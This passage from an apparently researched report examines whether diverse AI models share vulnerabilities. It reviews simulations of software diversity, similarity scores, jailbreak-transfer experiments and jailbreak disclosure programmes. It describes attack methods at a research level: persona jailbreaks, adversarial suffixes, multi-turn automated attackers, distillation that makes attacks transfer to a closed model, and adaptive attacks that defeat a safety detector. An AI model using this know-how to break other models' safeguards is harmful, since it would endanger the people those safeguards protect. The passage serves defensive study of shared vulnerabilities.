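When the attacker must break both, sharing a product makes success about ten times as likely, and d3 is 0.0064 / 0.0648, or about 0.10. When breaking either is enough, using different products nearly doubles the attacker's chance, because an exploit for either product works. The shared design is the safest arrangement in that case, so its d3 is 1.

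This trade-off does not depend on the particular numbers. For any two components,

P(either fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

If diversity leaves each component's own risk unchanged, any reduction in the chance that both fail raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. The amounts in the table differ slightly because Zhang and colleagues apply the 0.9 factor only to shared products. Applying it to all products would change the right-hand column to 0.0052 and 0.1388, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

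The two designs match the earlier examples of a model that checks another's output and assistants that can all read the same customer records. Buying a model from a new developer could make the checking design safer and the shared-records design less safe.

Zhang and colleagues derived the 0.08 from a standard scale for rating the severity of flaws, not from observed attacks. They set it deliberately low to represent flaws that nobody has yet announced. The direction of the results is reliable, but the size of the effect depends on this assumption. For example, if attackers could exploit each product half the time, using separate products would only cut the chance of breaking both from 0.405 to 0.25.

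### Evidence from simulated attacks

The records studied by Garcia and Han show how often products share flaws, but not how much damage a mixed network avoids. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) say that software diversity is not a cure-all because its effectiveness is hard to measure reliably. Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all estimated this effectiveness with simulations. Only Li and colleagues used similarity scores from real flaw records, and none of the three groups compared their results with attacks on working networks.

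In the worm simulations described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that adding diversity helped more in well-guarded networks, where a tenth of the possible points of attack were exposed at the start, than in networks where half were. A worm in a well-guarded network has to pass through some machines to reach others, so an unfamiliar product can block it, but when half the points are exposed, the worm can often go around that product.

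They also simulated attackers with a specific target. The same amount of diversity was less effective against these attackers than against worms, because the simulation let them exploit more kinds of product. If that assumption is realistic, diversity is a better defence against an attack that spreads automatically than against a skilled person willing to prepare several exploits.

Li and colleagues modelled an industrial network of the kind attacked by Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial equipment. A program chose each machine's products to make connected machines as dissimilar as possible. The simulated attacker had one exploit each for an operating system, a browser and a database. In 1,000 runs from each of five starting points, the attacker took between 1.5 and 3.2 times as long to reach the target in this network as in one that used the same products wherever possible.

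Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers required four machines to keep particular products, as company policy might require. From one starting point, the attacker's average time fell from 37.6 steps to 16.8, compared with 12.7 in the uniform network. From another, the attacker was slightly faster than in the uniform network. Even the results without this restriction probably overstate the benefit of diversity, because the simulation used Jaccard scores as infection probabilities and so underestimated how often connected machines share a flaw.

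### When diversity helps, harms or changes nothing

Chen and colleagues simulated a larger network of 2,003 computers and averaged their results over 100 runs. They varied the number of versions of each program, how likely each version was to be vulnerable, and how many flaws the attacker could exploit.

Diversity made no difference on average when the different versions were as vulnerable as the original and the attacker's stock of exploits grew in proportion to the number of flaws. As a simplified example, suppose each product has a 20% chance of being vulnerable, and the attacker can exploit any flaw. If every machine runs the same product, the attacker takes the whole network 20% of the time and gets nothing otherwise. If the machines are divided equally among ten independent products, the attacker takes an average of 20% of them. The expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing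 everything falls from 20% to about one in ten million, while the chance of losing something rises from 20% to 89%.

In the simulations, damage to the uniform network also rose in sudden jumps as the attacker gained exploits, while damage to the diverse network rose smoothly. An organisation that mainly fears a total outage could reasonably pay for diversity even if its average losses stayed the same.

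Diversity made networks less secure when the added products were more vulnerable. Moving about half the computers to an operating system that was twice as likely to be vulnerable raised the share of compromised applications from 37% to 45%. In another test, a network with ten versions of each program, each with a 20% chance of being vulnerable, suffered 1.5 times as much damage as a uniform network whose programs had a 10% chance. In *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues (2020) also warn that diversity can work only if each component is sufficiently secure on its own.

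Average damage fell when the new products were better, or when there were more flaws than the attacker could exploit. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a limited supply by giving the attacker two exploits for each program. Each version had a 20% chance of being vulnerable, so ten versions had about two flaws between them. The attacker could exploit both, and adding versions up to ten therefore made no significant difference. Beyond ten, the attacker could not exploit every flaw and security improved, although the gains became smaller after about 60 versions. Few organisations could run that many versions, but the threshold would be lower if each version were less likely to have a flaw or the attacker had fewer exploits.

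In one test, diversifying applications, libraries and operating systems together reduced the share of compromised applications by 39%. But the researchers gave the diversified software a 10% chance of being vulnerable and the uniform software a 20% chance, so at least part of the improvement must have come from using less vulnerable software. The comparison cannot show how much, if any, came from variety.

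Chen and colleagues also examined versions that share flaws. If ten vulnerable versions have only five different flaws among them, an attacker needs five exploits instead of ten. Shared flaws made no difference to the damage when the attacker could already exploit everything, but they could increase it substantially when the attacker could exploit only some of the flaws. A similarity score is therefore most informative about attackers with a limited set of exploits.

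The researchers fitted a statistical model to their simulated results to compare the influence of 14 factors. The share of flaws the attacker could exploit had the largest effect on the number of compromised applications, with a coefficient of 0.73, compared with −0.14 for the number of versions. These coefficients depend on the ranges the researchers chose to simulate, so they do not measure how effective each defence is in general. They do suggest that an organisation with a limited budget should fix the flaws in the products it already runs before paying for more variety.

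## Choosing a similarity score for foundation models

Li and colleagues calculated similarities from public records of which flaws affect which products. Foundation models have no comparable record, so an organisation must fill in the matrix Z another way. In the experiments in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), images that jailbroke several models often worked on another model that was "highly similar" to them, but the paper doesn't define that phrase mathematically. The table lists seven candidate similarity scores.

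| Score | How to compute it | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or family | 1 for a match, an assumed lower value otherwise | Name of the underlying model | Almost none |
| Recorded lineage | A value that depends on what the models share, such as a base model | Documentation of how each model was made | Research time |
| Training data overlap | Documents in both datasets, divided by documents in either | Both datasets | Comparing enormous collections of text |
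| Representation similarity | Overlap in which inputs each model places close together | Internal activations | Running each model on thousands of prompts |
| Error agreement | Shared wrong answers, usually adjusted for chance | Ability to ask questions | Running a benchmark on each model |
| Output similarity | How far one model's text helps to compress the other's | Ability to ask questions | Thousands of responses per model |
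| Attack overlap | Attacks that work on both models, divided by attacks that work on either | Ability and permission to attack both | Many responses per model, and judging them |

Only attack overlap measures shared vulnerability directly. The others measure something that may accompany it.

### Developer, lineage and training data

A model's developer is easy to look up, but sharing a developer doesn't show how much two models have in common. Lineage is more specific because it distinguishes two products fine-tuned from one base model, which start from the same pretraining, from two generations of a company's models, which may share only some data and methods.

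Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of shared origin matters for jailbreaks in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three base models that differed only in the random seed of the pretraining run. They safety-trained two copies of each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt worked. In the table, a "reliable" jailbreak worked at least 90% of the time.

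| What the two models share | Correlation between the models | Reliable jailbreaks on one that are reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a base model made far more difference than sharing data. This favours scoring similarity by lineage rather than data overlap, which is also more practical because commercial developers rarely publish their training data. The data did affect how vulnerable a model was overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked.

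The last column suggests that switching to a new base model offers only limited protection. More than half of the reliable jailbreaks carried over even when the two base models shared neither a training run nor a dataset. Part of the reason may be that every model learned to refuse from the same safety data. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different safety data, but again gave the same data to all the models they compared, so the study can't show what happens when two developers train their models to refuse in different ways. The models were also small, with at most a billion parameters, and all came from one research project.

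Lineage scores can also be wrong because the public record is incomplete. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The match does not prove a common origin, but a buyer relying on public records would have treated them as unrelated.

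### Representation similarity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These lists may differ in length between models, so a tester can't simply subtract one model's list from another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, avoided this problem by comparing which inputs produce similar activations within each model.

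They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations for the last piece of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations and drew an edge to each. This gives one graph per model, G_A and G_B, and the similarity score is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either graph:

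m = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The score m is Jaccard similarity again, computed on edges instead of software flaws. If two models share 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, m is 50/150, or 0.33. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, giving an m of about 0.005.

The method takes fairly little compute because the models don't have to write any responses. But it requires access to activations, which usually limits it to models whose weights are public. A company that can reach a model only through the developer's website or API can't use this method.

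The score also depends on the prompts, the layer and the number of neighbours. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because it best predicted jailbreak transfer among their models, so it may work less well on new ones. They used harmless prompts to keep refusal behaviour out of the comparison, so two models with the same pretraining but quite different safety training could still look very similar. A score of 0.33 does not mean that a third of attacks transfer. To use m in Z, someone would first have to estimate the transfer rate for each value of m from pairs already tested.

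### Agreement in errors

Anyone who can send questions to two models can compare their mistakes. One simple measure is how often the models give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues found an average of 60%, the figure the Gradient Institute cites, for 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

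The same paper also estimates what raises agreement between models. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added only 5.0 points, while sharing a company added 6.6 and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Buying from a second company may therefore help less if both companies sell highly accurate models.

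Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score that also adjusts for how accurate the models are:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. For one question, this chance is Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. If a service doesn't reveal the probabilities, a tester can enter 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest.

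The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)w

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and w is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1. Negative values, down to −1, mean less agreement than chance. Z can't contain negative values, so a user would have to replace any negative κ with 0.

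Similarity measures can give very different results for the same answers. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 four-option questions right. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on seven of those 10. The table includes error consistency, an older measure that counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Effective number of the two models |
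|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 7/10 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Second model wrong when the first is wrong | 10/20 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Error consistency | (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| Goel and colleagues' κ | (0.77 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) | 0.34 | 1.50 |

Only the 0.50 score corresponds to a transfer rate. Multiplying it by the first model's 20% error rate gives the correct joint failure rate of 10%. The chance-adjusted scores are lower because they remove the failures that two independent models would share anyway. This makes them better for judging whether two models are alike but unsuitable for estimating how often both will fail.

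The adjustment assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, which is often untrue. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A plausible wrong option could attract models that have little else in common. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly.

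The order of the answer options can also affect measured similarity. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that after allowing for overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model. Testers can check for it by rotating the options and repeating the test.

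Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and used κ to compare each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though κ adjusts for chance. Question difficulty explained little of the increase.

### Do models from one family share more errors?

Several 2026 studies compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 configurations of AI judges used to check product information for online shops. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough numerical estimates. Hossain and colleagues compared six leading commercial models, three of them versions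 of Google's Gemini, as judges of other models' answers.

| Study | Error correlation within a family or provider | Error correlation across families or providers |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Shared base models probably explain part of the gap in Bugaud's study. Three of the five models in the largest family were fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, and another family was one model with two different prompts. A buyer comparing two separately trained models from one developer should expect a smaller gap.

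The studies that found no family effect have limits too. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that questions with extremely large or small answers inflated their correlations, which could hide a modest difference between families. Hossain and colleagues had only three models from one provider. In a separate test with smaller models, they found a family effect on one dataset and the reverse on another. But they used only one model per family, prompted in two ways, so the result is weak evidence about choosing between developers.

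Another result is evidence against using family names as a similarity score. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which were more alike than two Qwen models of different sizes. Together, these studies suggest that a shared base model matters a good deal, while a shared developer has a smaller and less consistent effect.

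Even where family matters, errors overlap heavily across families. Bugaud used the eigenvalues of the correlation table to estimate that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the questions. The simpler formula used for judges would give about 1.7, and at a correlation of 0.53 it could never exceed 1.9, however many new families someone added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used that formula and found a similar result, with nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

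Adding weaker models can raise these numbers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five of the smaller models to the six commercial ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three of the commercial models alone.

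### Similarity in ordinary text

Another option is to compare what models write when there is no correct answer. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from ten families to interpret psychotherapy cases. Based on how close the responses were in meaning, their Vendi Score was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated responses from a single model. The other 15 models therefore seemed to add very little.

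Similarity of meaning does not show that the models also fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and found no clear link between similarity of meaning and shared wrong answers after adjusting for ability.

They had more success with a measure based on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, it can store them together in less space than it needs for each separately. With C as the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

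(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that came only from how often different characters appeared. They estimated that part by scrambling each response and compressing it again.

Pairs of models with a greater corrected distance shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was weak (−0.22), and the results on six of the benchmarks were compatible with no effect. Without the correction, pairs with a greater distance shared slightly more failures. A buyer can use this score without access to a model's internals, but the study collected 5,000 responses per model. It tested whether the score predicted wrong answers, not successful attacks.

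### Why error agreement may not match attack overlap

Tieman and Markou argue that people should define diversity by the failure it is meant to prevent. An organisation worried about attacks therefore has reason to treat all the figures about ordinary errors with caution.

A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A jailbreak often gets a model to answer a request that it is able to answer but was trained to refuse. Two companies could train on much the same web text, giving their models the same factual misconceptions, and then teach refusal with different examples. Two otherwise different models could also learn refusal from the same public safety dataset. Prompt injection depends on whether a model can tell its user's instructions from text it is reading, which most exam questions don't test.

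An attacker also searches for inputs that work, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a detector that used a model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It scored 0.93 on ordinary prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but blocked none of the prompts from an attacker who had adapted to it. Similarly, two models could make different mistakes on nearly every ordinary question and still both fail on an input designed to defeat them.

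Error agreement could still be useful if the same features of training cause both kinds of failure. Chang and colleagues' results make this plausible for models with a shared base, but error scores can't be used in Z as estimates of attack transfer until someone has tested whether they predict it.

### Overlap in successful attacks

The most direct method is to try the same attacks on both models. Each successful attack plays the role of a recorded flaw in Li and colleagues' comparison of software. This improves on counting shared flaws in one respect. Han and colleagues found that products with the same flaw sometimes needed different attack code, whereas attack overlap counts only attacks that worked on both models.

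In the earlier example of 200 attacks, the transfer rates were 60% and 75%, but the Jaccard similarity is only 0.50, because 30 attacks broke both models out of the 60 that broke at least one. The transfer rates are better entries for Z, for the same reasons as with software flaws, and they require no extra testing.

The test can be expensive. Chang and colleagues collected about 64,000 responses to jailbreaks from each model, although a buyer comparing a few products could manage with far fewer. Getting permission to run it may be harder than paying for it, because developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to produce harmful output.

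Testers also have to decide what counts as the same attack. Suppose one prompt gets model A to write a fake customer review and another gets model B to write one, but neither prompt works on both models. The models overlap in the requests they fail on, but not in the prompts that succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that researchers often confuse these two kinds of overlap. A common-mode failure, as defined here, requires a single prompt that works on both models. Overlap in requests matters more if the attacker has time to prepare a separate prompt for each model.

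Chance variation makes models look more different than they are. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack method twice against one unprotected model, and the correlation between the requests that succeeded in each run was only 0.62. A tester who got that figure for two products might conclude that they were fairly diverse even though both used the same model. Testers can correct for this by testing each model at least twice and using its similarity to itself as the baseline. Chang and colleagues made a similar correction using differences between repeated responses.

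Errors in judging the responses can instead make models look more alike than they are. If an automated judge mistakes a certain style of refusal for compliance, two models that refuse in that style will appear to share vulnerabilities. Chang and colleagues estimated the average success rate of jailbreaks at 53% using an automated judge, but lowered the estimate to 28% after checking a sample of its labels. When two of them labelled the responses of four models by hand, sharing a pretraining run still made a difference, though a smaller one than under the judge's labels.

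The score also depends on the collection of attacks. Rewording one successful jailbreak 50 times would add 50 attacks without revealing a new weakness, so testers should group close variants together. Results from one kind of attack may not apply to another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a safeguard that let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker let through 19% from another. An organisation that faces both jailbreaks and prompt injections therefore needs a separate table of similarities for each.

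Statistically adjusting a similarity score for attack difficulty can help explain why two models fail together, but it can also hide risk. Some jailbreaks work on nearly every model. Removing their effect makes it easier to see which pairs of models have an unusual amount in common, but they are also the jailbreaks most likely to compromise every model in a pool. An organisation should include them when estimating its joint risk.

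### The missing database of attacks

A public database listing attacks and the models each one affects would spare organisations much of this testing. Public collections of jailbreak prompts already exist, and Chang and colleagues drew on seven sources, but buyers also need to know which current products each attack works on. Chang and colleagues published results for every prompt and model in their study, identifying the prompts by number and source instead of printing them. A database could use the same approach to report shared vulnerabilities without distributing the attacks, but the 150 models in the study were small research models.

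For commercial models, the information mostly stays with the developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and they argue strongly for reform. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no programme for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, he received only an automated reply.

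OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to publish their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement applies even after the company has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may tell another company whose model has the same weakness. The agreements therefore restrict information that a buyer would need to estimate how much the models' jailbreaks overlap.

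Some newer arrangements are more open:

- Anthropic has a programme for jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model assist with cyberattacks. It requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it.
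- Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Developers otherwise grade reports by their own criteria, which they often keep private.
- FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws across companies since 1988.

FLARE-AI is the closest of these to the system behind ordinary software vulnerability records, but it is new and depends on developers' cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would assess each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and publish statistics after developers have had time to fix the problem. Totals for each model would help buyers judge how robust it is, but they wouldn't show whether two models are vulnerable to the same attacks. To show that, each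 entry would have to list the exact model versions tested, including those that resisted the attack. Otherwise an untested model would look the same as a safe one, which is already a weakness of the software records.

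## Testing whether model similarity predicts jailbreak transfer

An easy-to-compute similarity score is useful for security only if it predicts which attacks two models will share. To test whether their score does this, Angell and colleagues compared it with the results of jailbreaking 20 models. The score measures how often two models place the same harmless prompts close together in their activations.

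### The experiment

All 20 models have public weights, and they range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Seven belong to Meta's Llama family, seven to Google's Gemma and six to Alibaba's Qwen. The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public test set that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which makes 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, producing about two million responses in total. An AI judge scored each response from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 1, for full help with the harmful request.

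Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest. If a model refuses nine times and complies fully once, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Success matters more if the attacker can keep trying, while strength shows how reliably the prompt works. Testers who collect only one response can easily get the wrong answer, because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

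For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength against model A predicted whether it would succeed against model B, where success meant a score of 0.5 or more. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that broke B was stronger against A than a randomly chosen one that failed against B, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength against A predicts success against B no better than chance, and 1 means that every jailbreak that broke B was stronger against A than every one that failed against B.

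### Why AUROC is not a transfer rate

AUROC measures how well one model's failures predict another's, not how many attacks work on both. Two invented cases show how much the two can differ. In each, a tester tries 200 attacks, and 50 of them break model A.

| | Attacks that break B | Attacks that break both | Transfer rate from A to B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is robust, and only the two strongest attacks on A break it | 2 | 2 | 4% | 1.00 |
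| B is weak, and its failures are unrelated to A's | 160 | 40 | 80% | 0.50 |

The robust model is the better backup for A, even though it has the highest possible AUROC. Using AUROC values in the similarity matrix Z would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

AUROC can also be above 0.5 when two models have no particular weakness in common. In the earlier example of a collection that mixes crude and skilled attacks, it is about 0.63. StrongREJECT is also a mixture. The conference version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request into a cipher. Such differences probably raise the AUROC of every pair.

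### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) called this a loose correlation. A high similarity score is therefore a good reason not to count two models as diverse, but a buyer looking for models that will fail separately can't rely on a low score to find them.

Similarity and jailbreak transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues suggest that the relationship strengthens as models get larger. But only six of the 20 models are that large: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Gemma. They form 15 pairs, four of them within a family. Angell pointed out in the talk that pairs from the same family were generally more similar, so a few related models could account for much of the trend. Testing only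 the pairs from different families would show whether the similarity score helps predict transfer beyond identifying models from the same family.

An audience member raised the problem, mentioned earlier, that safety training can change how a model responds to attacks while hardly changing its similarity score. All 20 models had been through safety training, so the experiment never compared a model with safety training to one without it. Angell accepted that someone could construct a counterexample, but argued that using harmless prompts made the test harder to pass and any correlation more impressive. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but the score still wouldn't help a company that buys a well-guarded model and a fine-tuned copy that has lost its refusals.

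Averaging the AUROC over both directions also hides differences between them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed successful attacks among several open models and found that transfer was strongly one-way. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this asymmetry.

Shared safety data may explain some of the strong transfer between dissimilar models. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreaks that worked most often on one of their small research models and tried them on a model with a different pretraining run and different pretraining data. On average, those jailbreaks worked 92% as often on the second model, but both models, like the others in the study, had the same safety data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a second model in 67% of cases when the two shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% when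 they came from separate runs on the same data. An attacker who prepares on a model from a different pretraining run than the target may therefore miss the best attack but still have many that work.

Computing Angell's similarity score for Chang and colleagues' public models would be a good test of whether similarity predicts jailbreak transfer, because the models all have the same developer, architecture and safety training.

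### Making two models more alike

Similarity and transfer could be correlated because of something else that related models share. So Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer changed. They used distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
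| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |

Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals, so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse, but none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose by 0.14 in the Gemma–Qwen pair (from 0.28 to 0.42) and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These are large changes, since few of the original pairs scored above 0.5. Distillation within a model family had almost no effect on similarity.

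Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of 10,329 jailbreaks and for new ones that the researchers optimised against the student. They measured transfer by taking jailbreaks that were strong against the student and averaging their success against the teacher.

For the fixed set of jailbreaks, distillation made the student's failures a better guide to the teacher's, but it did not expose the teacher to any new attack. The teacher and the jailbreaks stayed the same, so each prompt was as effective against the teacher as before. Distillation could change only which prompts counted as strong against the student.

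In one example from the talk, a well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen 2.5 7B but was much weaker against Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to it. When a prompt like this drops off the list of strong jailbreaks, measured transfer to Llama goes up, even though the two models have one fewer failure between them. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions from this jailbreak, which showed the largest gap between models, but it does show that a student model can pick up its teacher's resistance as well as its weaknesses.

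The optimised jailbreaks are better evidence of a real danger. Strong attacks prepared on the distilled student worked on the teacher more often than those prepared on the original student. The improvement was marginal for the smallest pair of models, but Angell reported almost 50% or more for the larger pairs. An attacker could use the same approach against a closed model, because any customer can obtain its harmless answers.

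This experiment strengthens the case that similarity matters. The students kept their architecture and original pretraining, so those can't explain the increase in transfer. But distillation changes a model's writing style and willingness to answer as well as its representations, and any of these might be responsible. A useful control would be to train the same student on a different teacher's answers and see whether transfer to the first teacher rises by less. The 2025 version of the paper says the added similarity "causally" improves transfer, while the abstract of Angell and colleagues' conference version says distillation "systematically" increases it. The second wording is safer, since the experiment used only three pairs and one training set-up.

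Two developers' models can become more alike if one learns from the other. The effect may extend to larger groups. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that it took fewer attacks to break a whole pool of models after they had all trained on the same teacher model.

### Earlier failures to transfer

Angell and colleagues cite two 2024 studies as evidence that jailbreaks transfer inconsistently, especially to models with heavy safety training. Meade, Patel and Reddy studied text triggers that earlier researchers had presented as universal. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* tested more than 40 open models that accept images. Images optimised against one model, or several at once, jailbroke those models but had little or no effect on others.

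The image result seems to favor relying on diversity, but it may not apply to text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) and its conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, propose that this is because every language model can receive the same text, whereas each vision-language model converts an image into internal numbers with a component trained for that model alone. An attack that depends on one model's internal numbers should not be expected to work on another model unless the two models' numbers are arranged similarly.

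The researchers tested this idea by attacking language models through their internal representations rather than their text input. These attacks worked on the models they targeted but failed on others, as the image attacks had. In vision-language models, attacks on internal representations could transfer if the models represented images similarly enough. These results support using representation similarity to predict whether image attacks will transfer. They also suggest that text jailbreaks can spread between models whose representations differ, which fits the dissimilar pairs that Angell and colleagues found.

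A single similarity score may not suit every text attack either. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines short strings of nonsense that attackers add to a request. It uses the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Whether the strings transferred depended partly on how strongly the request alone activated this pattern and on how far the string pushed the model away from it. A score based only on harmless prompts would largely miss both factors. In the talk, Angell also doubted that the same mechanism explains persona jailbreaks, which were the most successful and most transferable in the experiment.

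### Transfer between developers in 2026

More recent studies have tried text attacks on commercial models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an automated attacker against one model and then used it on others. The attacker holds a conversation with its target over several turns.

| Attacker trained against | Tested on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | The same model | 88% |
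| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B | 43% |
| gpt-oss 20B | The same model | 84% |
| gpt-oss 20B | GPT-4o | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The same model | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% |
| A mix of models | GPT-4o | 75% |
| A mix of models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% |

The results for the attacker trained on Qwen 2.5 7B are nearly the comparison a buyer needs. Its success rate was about 20 percentage points higher against a larger Qwen model than against models from two other developers. An attacker trained against the OpenAI model succeeded 84% of the time, so the gap is not simply due to that model being harder to break. The larger Qwen model has no equivalent figure, so part of the gap could still be due to it being easier to break.

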